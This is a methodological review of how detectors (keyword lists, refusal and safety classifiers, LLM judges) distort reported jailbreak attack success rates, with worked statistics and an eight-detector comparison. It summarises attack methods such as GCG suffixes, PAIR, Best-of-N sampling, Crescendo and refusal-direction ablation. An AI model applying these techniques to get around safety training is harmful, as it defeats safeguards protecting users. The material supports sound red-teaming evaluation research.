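# How keyword, refusal and LLM-judge detectors change reported attack success rates

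## How attack success is measured

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to decline requests for harmful material such as malware, weapons instructions or fabricated news. Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find where that training fails, and a jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to produce something it would normally decline to. Researchers summarise the results as an attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attack attempts, or of harmful requests, that count as successful. They cite the rate as evidence that a proposed attack works or that a proposed defence helps, and benchmarks rank models by it.

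One study can produce thousands of responses, and having experts judge which attacks succeeded is slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a detector, which may be a list of phrases, a trained classifier, or another language model with grading instructions. Detectors make mistakes, and if they make more of them, or different ones, when an attack adapts to its target or takes several turns, the reported success rate can change even though the model is as safe as before.

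### One response, from request to rate

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives a harmless example in which an attacker asks a model for fake news. The model writes an obvious joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that the story is false.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, sets out the chain from there in symbols. The harmful request is *q*, here the request for fake news. An attack *J* turns it into a prompt *p* = *J*(*q*), perhaps by wrapping it in a role-play or adding a string of odd characters at the end; the crudest attack leaves it alone. The target model *M*, the model under attack, receives *p* and returns a response *r*, here the pizza headline. A detector *E* then takes the request and the response and returns a verdict, 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. (Some detectors return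 a score, and a cutoff turns the score into a 1 or a 0.) The average verdict over *N* attempts is the rate:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(E) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(q_i, r_i)$$

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) writes the rate as a function of the detector, the *E* in brackets on the left, because different detectors can give different rates on the same prompts and responses. A detector adds 1/*N* to the rate if it outputs 1 for the pizza headline, and nothing if it outputs 0.

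The denominator *N* can count either attempts or requests. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) divides successes by total attempts, while *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides by the number of forbidden requests, however many prompts the attack uses on each. The two rates differ widely for attacks that collect many responses per request. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), such an attack is usually counted as successful on a request if the detector flags any one response. If an attacker tries a request 20 times and the detector flags one response, the success rate is 5% per attempt but 100% per request. If that flag was a mistake, the request is wrongly counted as a success.

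Response length can also change the measured success rate, because a keyword rule may classify the opening of a response differently from the whole. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, therefore fixes the length at 512 tokens (word fragments) for every target model.

The ideal replacement for *E* would be an oracle, which Ran and colleagues define as a function that returns 1 exactly when the response fulfils the forbidden intent in a harmful way. Nobody has such a function, so human readers are the usual substitute. Because they disagree with each other, Mu refers to a detector's "agreement" with human labels and avoids the word "correctness".

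### Four families of detector

Early jailbreak studies often relied on keyword detectors, which search the response for refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if they find none. Wan and colleagues use a list of 37 phrases, which includes "I'm sorry", "As an AI" and "cannot", but also "Hello!", "never" and "is not". The detector ignores the request and checks only whether the model refused in one of these 37 ways. The pizza headline contains none of the phrases, so it counts as a successful attack. If the model had said the story "is not true" instead of calling it false, the detector would have recorded a refusal.

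A refusal classifier addresses the same question with a trained model, which can in principle recognise refusals in unfamiliar words. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains one on pairs of prompts and responses, with separate outputs for refusal and harm. It separates them because a harm label cannot show whether a model refused. If a user asks how to kill a Python process, a routine computing task, the model may wrongly refuse or correctly help, and both responses are harmless. A refusal label cannot replace a harm label either, since the pizza headline is not a refusal but would probably harm no one.

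Safety classifiers label text as harmful or safe. Meta's Llama Guard checks the request and the response against a list of hazard categories. Wan and colleagues gave OpenAI's moderation service only the response. For the pizza headline, the label largely depends on whether the list includes misinformation. Mu notes more generally that a response can contain toxic language without answering the request, and that a dangerous answer can be written in neutral language.

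The HarmBench classifier also belongs to this family, since it is a language model that Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. It takes a description of the requested behaviour and the model's response, and classifies whether the response is an instance of that behaviour. This is closer to judging whether the model did what the attacker asked than whether the text is unsafe. Some cases are debatable, such as whether a joke headline counts as writing fake news.

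An LLM judge is a general language model with a grading prompt, which determines what it judges. The four prompts that Wan and colleagues took from published papers differ widely. In one, the judge sees only the response and rates its harmfulness from 1 to 5. In another, it also sees the request and answers "safe" or "unsafe". A third lists 14 kinds of harm, has a slot for the chat history, and calls for scores from 0 to 10. In the last, the judge decides whether the response is an instance of the requested behaviour, under rules that exclude vague or very short instances. A scale also requires a cutoff for success, which on a 1-to-5 scale could be 3 or 5. *AlcaTRAz* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, notes that researchers often collapse such scales into yes or no.

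Newer judges break the decision into steps. StrongREJECT first checks for refusal, which scores zero, and then rates how specific and how convincing the remaining responses are. JADES splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each. JailMeter extracts the passages relevant to the original request and judges only those, because the wording of a jailbreak prompt can mislead a judge. For the same reason, it matters whether a detector receives the plain request *q* or the attacker's rewritten prompt *p* as "the request", and papers use both.

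Human readers can try to judge directly whether a response could cause harm, but they also need a criterion. Wan and colleagues' criterion depends on severity. For weapons or hacking, a response that agrees and gives steps is a success even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the content must plausibly cause harm, so the pizza headline is a failed attack. A response that agrees to explain bomb-making but then gives a recipe for sauce is also a failed attack. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a five-level compliance scale that counts level 3 and above as harmful. Level 4 covers responses that largely comply but recast the request as fiction. A reader could defensibly put the pizza headline there, where it would count as harmful. Human labels are the best reference available, but two sets of labels may measure different things.

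### Attack sophistication and interaction mode

Attacks differ in how much feedback they use to find a prompt that works. From least to most:

1. A direct request sends the harmful request as it stands.
2. A fixed template wraps the request in ready-made text, often a role-play that circulates online. PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, which Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe, ships with a library of templates that have a blank for the request.
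3. Machine-optimised text comes from an algorithm. The best-known method, GCG, adds a suffix to the request and swaps its tokens step by step to make an affirmative answer more likely.
4. In attacks such as PAIR, a second language model writes the prompt, looks at what came back from the target, and rewrites.
5. A search guided by a detector's score uses the verdict itself as the signal. GCG-REINFORCE puts a judge's ratings into GCG's loop, so that the search favours suffixes whose responses the judge rates as harmful.

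This order ranks the attacks by how much they use feedback from the target, not necessarily by how well they work. Direct requests and templates are static because their prompts are fixed before the test. PAIR and GCG-REINFORCE are adaptive. GCG falls in between because its search uses the target's internal probabilities, but the finished suffix is a fixed string that anyone can replay against another model.

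Some published attacks do not fit a single level. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes PAIR's attacker model as receiving feedback from both a safety judge and the target, yet classifies PAIR among the attacks that run independently of judge feedback. Best-of-N is also hard to place. It makes small random changes to the characters of a prompt, samples many responses (up to 10,000 per request), and keeps the one that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. The judge's ratings do not affect the prompts, but every extra sample is another chance for the judge to err in the attacker's favour.

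A reported success rate is especially suspect when the detector that guides the attack's search also scores the result. Mazeika and colleagues found several earlier papers that scored an attack on the same metric it had optimised, and they recommend using a held-out classifier that the attack could not optimise against.

An attack's interaction mode is separate from whether it is static or adaptive, and describes whether the attack takes one message, a conversation, or a task in which the model uses tools. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines a single-turn attack as one that succeeds in one query without using conversation history. Adaptive attacks often meet that definition. PAIR, for example, may go through dozens of drafts, but it sends each one to the target as a fresh message, so the detector has one request and one response to score. Purpura and colleagues list such attacks under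 "multi-turn" and call them iterative, which makes them easy to confuse with attacks like Crescendo, where each message builds on the target's earlier answers and the conversation moves gradually from a harmless question to a harmful one. An attack can also be multi-turn and static, as when an attacker sends a fixed script of five messages regardless of how the target answers.

Multi-turn attacks give the detector more text to read and make "success" harder to define. A detector that reads only the last response may miss harmful content that the attacker collected in pieces. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, recommends that researchers state whether success means one harmful response or the completion of a harmful task. A tool-using agent may also cause harm through an action, such as sending an email, that barely shows in the text of its reply. The attacker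 may not be the user, because harmful instructions can come from a web page that the agent opens.

### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose a red team collects 200 responses, the pizza headline among them, and human readers label every one. The counts below are invented.

| | Readers: success | Readers: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector: success | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Detector: failure | 10 | 130 | 140 |
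| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

In this report, a positive is a response that counts as a successful attack. The 20 responses at the top right are false positives, failed attacks that the detector counts as successes. With a keyword list as the detector, these include the pizza headline. The 10 at the bottom left are false negatives, successful attacks that the detector misses. The reported ASR is 60/200, or 30%, while the rate based on the readers' judgments is 25%.

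Precision is the share of the detector's positives that readers also call successes: 40/60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of readers' successes that the detector finds: 40/50, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.73, and it is high only if both are. The false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that the detector counts as successes, 20/150 or 0.13. (It is easy to confuse with the complement of precision, which has the same numerator but divides by the detector's positives.)

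Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The detector and the readers agree on 170 of the 200 responses, a rate of 0.85. But the detector labels 30% of responses as successes and the readers label 25%, so if both labelled at random at those rates, their expected agreement would be 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60. Kappa divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.85 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

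These figures all describe one cutoff, whereas ROC-AUC covers every cutoff. It is the probability that the detector scores a random successful attack above a random failed one, with ties counting half, so chance performance is 0.5. For a detector that outputs only 1 or 0, ROC-AUC can be calculated from the table. A success outscores a failure with probability 0.80 × 0.87, or 0.69, and ties with it with probability 0.28. Adding half the ties gives an ROC-AUC of 0.69 + 0.14 = 0.83. Unlike recall and ROC-AUC, precision, F1 and kappa change with prevalence, the true share of successes among the responses.

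Many papers on refusal detection instead use "positive" to mean a refusal, and PyRIT (Lopez Munoz et al.) lets users score for either attack success or refusal. Counting every failed attack in the table as a refusal gives the detector 130 true positives (the bottom-right cell), a precision of 130/140 and a recall of 130/150. F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.90, even though the detector's verdicts are the same. Kappa stays at 0.625, and ROC-AUC stays at 0.83 if the scores are reversed too. A failed attack that the detector labelled a success was a false positive under the earlier definition and is now a missed refusal.

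The reversal also assumes that every response is either a refusal or a success. Rao and colleagues had to make a similar assumption when they tested safety classifiers on refusal detection, counting "harmful" as compliance and "safe" as refusal. They thought this mapping was more likely to work on harmful prompts, and reported those separately. The pizza headline is a counterexample even for harmful prompts, because it is safe but not a refusal.

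Detector errors raise two questions. The first is whether recall falls as attacks move up the ladder or spread over several turns, so that detectors miss more of the successes that take the most effort to produce. The second is whether error rates differ enough between conditions to change a comparison. A condition is one combination of attack, interaction mode and target model. A detector that overcounts equally for two models may still rank them correctly, but if it overcounts only for the safer model, it can make that model look less safe than the other.

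## How detector errors change the reported rate

A detector flags some responses because the attack succeeded and others by mistake. Let *p* be the true success rate among the responses, *r* the detector's recall and *f* its false positive rate. Real successes make up a share *p* of the responses, and the detector flags a fraction *r* of them. Failures make up the other 1 − *p*, and it flags a fraction *f* of those. On average, the reported rate is

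$$\text{reported} = p\,r + (1-p)\,f = f + (r-f)\,p$$

For the 200 invented responses above, *p* = 0.25, *r* = 0.80 and *f* = 0.133, which gives 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, the 30% that the detector reported.

The right-hand form is a straight line in *p* that goes from *f*, when every attack fails, to *r*, when every attack works. A detector with a 5% false positive rate therefore gives an ASR of 5% for a model that refuses everything, and a detector with a recall of 0.40 gives an ASR of only 40% for an attack that always works.

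Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this relation for LLM judges in general. They also show that false positives and misses cancel out when the true rate equals *f*/(*f* + 1 − *r*). The detector overstates true rates below that point and understates those above it. The point is 40% for the 200 responses and 75% for a judge with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3. False positives therefore matter most on well-defended models, where most attacks fail, and misses matter most for attacks that usually work.

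### How a ranking can flip

Suppose one detector scores 1,000 responses to a static attack and 1,000 responses to an adaptive attack that runs over several turns. It does well on the static attack but misses most of the adaptive attack's successes, perhaps because the harmful content is spread over several messages.

| | Static attack | Adaptive multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 10% | 30% |
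| Recall | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Successes flagged | 95 | 120 |
| Failures flagged | 45 | 14 |
| Successes missed | 5 | 180 |
| Reported rate | 14.0% | 13.4% |
| Reported rate × precision | 9.5% | 12.0% |

The adaptive attack succeeds three times as often but has a lower reported rate. A researcher who saw only the reported rates would conclude that the extra effort of adapting the attack had no benefit.

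With the other numbers fixed, the ranking flips once recall on the adaptive attack drops below 0.42, which is a severe failure. That threshold depends on how far apart the attacks' true success rates are. If the adaptive attack's true rate were 15%, the two reported rates would be equal at a recall of 0.82, so a detector that most people would call good can reverse the ranking when the true rates are close.

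### Why precision is not enough

The easiest way to check a detector is to have people read only the responses it flagged. This gives its precision, and multiplying the reported rate by precision removes the false positives. Precision is 95/140 for the static attack and 120/134 for the adaptive attack, which gives adjusted rates of 9.5% and 12%.

The adjustment puts the attacks in the right order, but the gap is 2.5 percentage points instead of 20. The adjusted rate is always *p* × *r*, the share of responses that are successes and that the detector caught. The 180 missed successes are among the responses that nobody read, so checking the flagged ones more carefully cannot recover them. The adjustment also doesn't guarantee the right order. If recall on the adaptive attack had been 0.30, its adjusted rate would have been 9.0%, and the static attack would still have ranked higher.

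Dividing by recall as well would give the true rate exactly. But measuring recall requires human labels on unflagged responses too, to find the successes that the detector missed.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If *r* and *f* are known, solving the formula for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{\text{reported} - f}{r - f}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classic estimator of prevalence under measurement error. In the hypothetical case, the correction gives the true rate for both the static attack, (0.140 − 0.05)/0.90 = 10%, and the adaptive attack, (0.134 − 0.02)/0.38 = 30%.

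The smaller the denominator, *r* − *f*, the more the correction magnifies errors in the reported rate. Statisticians call this difference Youden's J, and it measures how much more often the detector flags a success than a failure. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the condition that *r* must exceed *f*. At *r* = *f*, the reported rate carries no information about *p*, and the formula divides by zero. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate becomes 1.1 points in the corrected rate for the static attack, 2.6 points for the adaptive attack, and 10 points for a detector with J = 0.1.

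In practice *r* and *f* are estimates too. Suppose the detector scored *n* responses, and people labelled a separate calibration sample with *m*₁ successes and *m*₀ failures. Writing *R* for the reported rate, the approximate variance that Lee and colleagues give is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{\dfrac{R(1-R)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{r(1-r)}{m_1}}{(r-f)^2}$$

With 1,000 scored responses and a calibration sample of 100 successes and 100 failures for each attack, the 95% intervals are about 5% to 15% for the static attack and about 19% to 41% for the adaptive one. These intervals are narrow enough to tell the attacks apart, but the adaptive attack's is very wide for a study with 1,000 responses. Scoring more responses shrinks only the first term in the numerator.

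The corrected rate can also be impossible. If *f* is 5% and the detector happens to flag only 4% of responses, the formula returns a negative success rate. Lee and colleagues cut their confidence intervals off at 0 and 1. The correction also adds variance while it removes bias, so the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites earlier work in epidemiology that shows this.

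Still, the raw rate's confidence interval is no more reliable. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 on test sets of 1,000 items, with 200 labelled items for calibration. Except at a few values of the true rate, the ordinary interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, whereas the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. The ordinary interval accounts only for sampling error, so a bigger test set narrows it around the same biased rate.

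### The same detector at different success rates

The table below shows how much precision and F1 change with prevalence when the detector's error rates stay fixed (*r* = 0.9, *f* = 0.3).

| True rate | Reported rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33% | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 25% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 75% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 90% | 84% | 0.96 | 0.93 |

A detector with fixed error rates could have an F1 of 0.24 on a weak attack and 0.90 on a strong one, because F1 rises with prevalence. A rise in prevalence can also hide a fall in recall. F1 is therefore a poor measure of whether a detector performs worse on adaptive attacks, since a better attack raises prevalence.

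For the same reason, precision measured on one attack cannot correct the rate for another. Suppose precision is 0.50 when measured on an attack with a true rate of 25%. Multiplying by that precision turns a reported 60% into 30% for an attack with a true rate of 50%. Adding back misses at the rate found in the original sample only raises the estimate to 32%. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 50%. In simulations, Lee and colleagues found that estimators that rely on precision-like quantities become biased when prevalence differs between the calibration sample and the test, while Rogan–Gladen does not, provided *r* and *f* stay the same.

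Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) use the top row of the table as their central example in *Agentic Security*, where they call their treatment of detector error a "verification calculus". They assign a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.3 to the pattern matchers included in many red-teaming tools. Unlike the refusal lists described earlier, these matchers look for signs of compliance, such as an affirmative opening or the start of a numbered list. At a true attack success rate of 5%, their precision is 0.14, so about six in seven reported jailbreaks are false.

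Nobody measured the inputs to this figure. Noumi and colleagues introduce 0.9 and 0.3 as roughly how such tools perform on current models, but in their discussion they call the values "illustrative, not measured" and explain that no labelled ground truth existed for the real targets. They did observe that most of the responses recorded as jailbreaks in one large batch were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, but they give no count. This observation supports the direction of the error but doesn't establish its size.

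One proposed remedy is to pass every flagged response to a second, different judge. If that judge has recall *r* = 0.85 and false-positive rate *f* = 0.10, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, precision rises from 0.14 to 0.57. Recall falls from 0.90 to 0.77 because a success now counts only if both detectors flag it. A second judge that sees only flagged responses can remove false positives but cannot recover misses, and multiplying the reported rate by precision has the same limitation. If both detectors make the same mistakes, which is likely when they are two prompts to one model, the second adds little or nothing.

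Noumi and colleagues also describe successful attacks that are missed because the scorer never judges them. Some tools record a failed attack when the scorer can't evaluate a response, for instance because the provider blocked it or the call returned an error. Noumi and colleagues confirmed that PyRIT does this. If a share *u*₁ of successes and *u*₀ of failures can't be scored, the effective recall is *r*(1 − *u*₁) and the effective false positive rate is *f*(1 − *u*₀). They expect *u*₁ to be larger than *u*₀ because a provider is more likely to block a response when the attack is working. This is plausible, but they don't measure it.

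### A good ROC-AUC with a useless threshold

ROC-AUC is attractive for comparing detectors across attacks because it doesn't necessarily change with how common successful attacks are. But an attack success rate (ASR) is calculated at a single threshold, and a detector with a good ROC-AUC can still perform poorly at that threshold.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) evaluates detectors for a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text an agent will read. These detectors classify the inputs that tools return to the agent, whereas the detectors behind an ASR classify the model's responses. All the attacks were static. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, the detector ProtectAI v2 had a ROC-AUC of 0.82. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, it caught 0.5% of the injections. At its default threshold, it caught 58.6%, with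 a false positive rate of 20%.

These numbers are compatible because the threshold for a 1% false positive rate depends only on the highest-scoring harmless texts, about six of the 585 harmless tool outputs in the test set. If those six outscore nearly every injection, recall at that threshold is close to zero, even though a typical injection outscores a typical harmless text.

Suppose a detector of harmful *responses* had the same two operating points, and the true attack success rate were 5%. The reported rate would be 22% at the default threshold and 1% at the strict threshold, where nearly all flags would be false positives. The Rogan–Gladen correction would not help at the strict threshold, because recall there is lower than the false positive rate.

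ROC-AUC can rise while detection at a low false positive rate falls. Liu gave another detector, Sheltron, the user's request as extra input, a use that its documentation does not describe. Its ROC-AUC on AgentDojo rose from 0.86 to 0.91, but its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%.

### Many tries at one request

Everything so far counts each response once. When an attack tries a request many times and needs only one flagged response, small false positive rates add up. If the detector wrongly flags each failed response with probability *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *K* tries is

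$$1-(1-f)^K$$

With a false positive rate *f* of 1% and 100 tries, the chance of at least one false flag is 63%. If a model refused all 10,000 attempts, 100 for each of 100 requests, its reported ASR would be about 1% per attempt and about 63% per request. At 10,000 tries per request, the most that Best-of-N uses, a false positive rate of 0.01% gives the same 63%. Keeping the chance of a false flag below 5% over 100 tries requires *f* to be about 0.05% or less, or one mistake in 2,000 failed attempts.

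If five of the responses to a request are real successes, a detector with a recall of 0.40 per response has a 92% chance of catching at least one. When success is counted per request, sampling more responses therefore raises recall as well as the false positive rate, and both changes increase the reported rate.

Independence is a strong assumption, because a judge that misclassifies refusals which repeat the request's wording will probably do so on the same requests every time. Suppose the average false positive rate is still 1%, but the errors all fall on a tenth of the requests, where the rate is 10%. After 100 tries, about 10% of requests have at least one false positive, instead of 63%. If the judge always errs on 1% of requests and never on the rest, the figure stays at 1% for any number of tries. The 63% is therefore a worst case for this average *f*.

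Correlated errors distort the rate less than independent errors do, but they are harder to notice. Twenty flags on the same request look like strong confirmation, but they may all repeat the same mistake, which more tries would not average out.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show in *Comparison requires valid measurement* how much the spread of success rates across requests matters. They sampled Llama 2 chat models 49 times on each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are). Yet the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from practically no chance of success per try to a small chance, which made at least one success in 49 tries likely.

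That analysis assumes the judge makes no errors, so it treats the small chances of success as real. A judge with a small chance of wrongly marking responses to those same requests as successes would produce the same curve, and only human readers could tell the two cases apart.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of success rates needs "conceptual coherence", meaning that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and "measurement validity", meaning that each rate measures its quantity accurately. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Both numbers may be accurate, but the difference between them does not measure the drug's effect.

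Chouldechova and colleagues find this kind of mismatch in a well-known paper by Huang and colleagues, which reported a success rate of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG on the same model. Generation Exploitation drew 392 responses per request and kept the highest-scoring one, while GCG got a single response after 500 steps of optimisation. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so we cannot tell from this comparison which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88% on that model, although with a different judge.

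A reported attack success rate can be invalid because some of the test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed that earlier study's ten "harmful" requests about political activities and found that fulfilling one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. Even a detector that recognised compliance perfectly would overstate harm on these requests.

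One paper gives an example of two models with the same true success rate, 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, a 14-point difference that comes entirely from the judge's errors. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of successful attacks on the first model (*r* = 0.76) and wrongly counts 16% of failed attacks as successes (*f* = 0.16), while on the second model *r* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30.

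A defender of such comparisons could reply that researchers care about differences, and that a constant bias cancels when one rate is subtracted from another. The algebra partly supports this. If *r* and *f* are the same in both conditions, then

$$\text{reported}_1 - \text{reported}_2 = (r-f)(p_1-p_2)$$

and the order is right whenever *r* exceeds *f*. The size of the difference is wrong, since it shrinks by a factor of J, and ratios suffer more. In the prevalence table above, true rates of 5% and 25% become 33% and 45%, so a fivefold difference looks like an increase of about a third. But for the question of which attack is stronger or which model is safer, the reply is sound as long as the error rates are constant. Equal accuracy is not enough, as the case of the two models shows, and neither is equal J, which is 0.60 for both of them.

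Chouldechova and colleagues collect several signs that detectors' error rates vary. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often misclassified a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. In HarmBench, success rates fell as responses got longer. Extra text can hardly make a harmful answer harmless, so the more likely cause is that the judge's errors change with length. Other researchers found that made-up, useless answers trigger false positives in common judges. Attacks that add strings of nonsense characters may produce more of these answers, though this is a conjecture.

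Stronger evidence comes from cases where two detectors rank the same models in opposite orders. If both detectors applied the same definition of success and each had constant error rates, with *r* above *f*, both would rank the models correctly, apart from sampling noise, and so would agree. Andriushchenko and colleagues' own attack scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. Wan and colleagues also found that two detectors disagreed about which of two models was weaker on identical responses, while human labels showed little difference. At least one detector in each pair must have had different error rates on the two models or used a different definition of success. Wan and colleagues' counts show how much error rates can vary between models. Judged against one reader's labels, the HarmBench classifier, one of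 their two detectors, found 17 of 22 successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama 3, a recall of 0.77 against 0.38. It wrongly flagged six failed attacks on Llama 2 and none on Llama 3.

Fiedler measured similar variation in judges that mark exam answers as right or wrong. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3, a difference well beyond chance. On mathematics questions the gap was 0.12 and could have been noise. A judge's J can therefore be roughly constant across answering models on one task and vary widely on another, even when the prompt is the same for both tasks.

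This also limits the Rogan–Gladen correction. Measuring *r* and *f* once and using the same values for both conditions divides the reported difference by J without changing its sign. In the hypothetical case, using the static attack's error rates for both attacks gives 10% for the static attack and 9.3% for the adaptive one, so the ranking is still wrong. Fiedler found a real instance on MMLU-Pro, where a shared correction ranked the less accurate model higher, with high apparent confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction did worse than no correction once the judge's J differed enough between two models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's performance separately for each target model and jailbreak method, which they say jailbreak studies rarely do.

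## What happens when detectors are swapped on the same responses

Researchers can directly measure how much a reported attack success rate depends on the detector by saving the responses and scoring them again with another detector. The attack, target model and responses stay the same, so any change in the rate comes from the detector.

*Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman et al., 2024), an early comparison of red-teaming tools, tested four scanners, which are programs that send a model a stock of attacks and report how many succeed. On GPT-4o, the success rate for jailbreak prompts was 55% with garak, a scanner associated with Nvidia, 49% with Meta's CyberSecEval, 9% with PyRIT and 8% with Giskard. Each scanner used its own attacks and its own detectors, so the detectors were not scoring the same responses. The rates alone therefore can't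 establish whether garak had stronger attacks or more generous detectors.

Brokman and colleagues also labelled more than 1,000 responses by hand and found that the least accurate scanner's detectors got 37% of verdicts wrong. One keyword rule counted the word "unethical" as a refusal when the model had just offered to write unethical content. An LLM judge scored another response as a failed attack because it contained a refusal, although the response went on to give advice on hiding one's tracks online.

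### How 76 papers decide what counts as success

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers selected from 433 search results. Of these, 66 reported an attack success rate. To decide which attacks had succeeded, 39 papers used a named classifier (most often Llama Guard, in 10), 35 used an LLM judge, 14 used keyword matching and 13 used human annotation. Many papers combined several of these methods.

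Five papers gave their own definition of harm, 23 used one from earlier work, 18 left it to the evaluating model, and 23 gave none, with some papers counted in more than one group. In many of these studies, the choice of detector therefore also determined the definition of harm. The review covers papers that describe their work as red teaming, so it may miss jailbreak studies that use other terms.

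### Eight detectors on 2,080 responses

Wan and colleagues ran eight detectors from these papers on the same responses. They used all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely reused set of harmful requests, with two target models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and two attacks. One attack was GCG, in a configuration that used less compute than the original. The other, refusal-direction ablation, changes the model instead of the prompt by removing an internal direction associated with refusing. This produced 2,080 responses. The first author labelled the 1,040 from GCG without seeing the detectors' results.

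By those labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, a total of 48 successes. The detectors' rates on the same responses ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The precision and recall in the table are calculated from the published counts of misses and false alarms.

| Detector | Llama 2 rate | Llama 3 rate | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
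| Keyword matching | 6.7% | 6.3% | 60% | 85% | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 69% | 94% | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 82% | 56% | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 22% | 27% | 0.21 |
| LLM judge, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 67% | 67% | 0.65 |
| LLM judge, safe/unsafe, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 76% | 79% | 0.76 |
| LLM judge, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 63% | 85% | 0.71 |
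| LLM judge, yes/no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 83% | 81% | 0.81 |

Keyword matching finds most of the successful attacks, but two in five of its positives are wrong. The HarmBench classifier's positives are more reliable, but it misses almost half the successes. OpenAI Moderation misses many successes, and many of its positives are wrong.

Checking a detector only by its overall rate can hide its errors. Across the two models, the judge with a 1–5 scale and no criteria flagged 48 responses, the same number as the human reader, so its pooled rate was right. But 16 of those 48 were false positives, and it missed 16 real successes.

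Overall agreement among the detectors is also misleading, because it hides their disagreement about most of the successful attacks. All eight gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses, and in 918 of those they judged that the attack had failed. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses labelled as successes.

Precision and recall here measure agreement with one person's labels. The annotator wrote the criterion after a pilot round and fixed it before the main labelling, but another reader could judge success differently. Wan and colleagues also mention that the annotator could not check some claims, such as an invented fact about an unfamiliar country's history. Because there were only 48 successes, the HarmBench classifier's recall of 56% has a wide 95% interval, from about 42% to 69%. Llama Guard ran without the list of hazard categories that its official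 template includes, so its results may not reflect the tool as Meta intended it to be used.

### Which model is weaker?

Six of the eight detectors give Llama 2 and Llama 3 attack success rates within one percentage point of each other, as the human labels do. But the HarmBench classifier makes Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, and OpenAI Moderation makes Llama 3 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 2. After a correction for multiple comparisons, only the OpenAI difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), and the human labels do not support it.

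The HarmBench classifier's result comes from its low recall on Llama 3. Of the 16 successes it missed there, 14 were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews.

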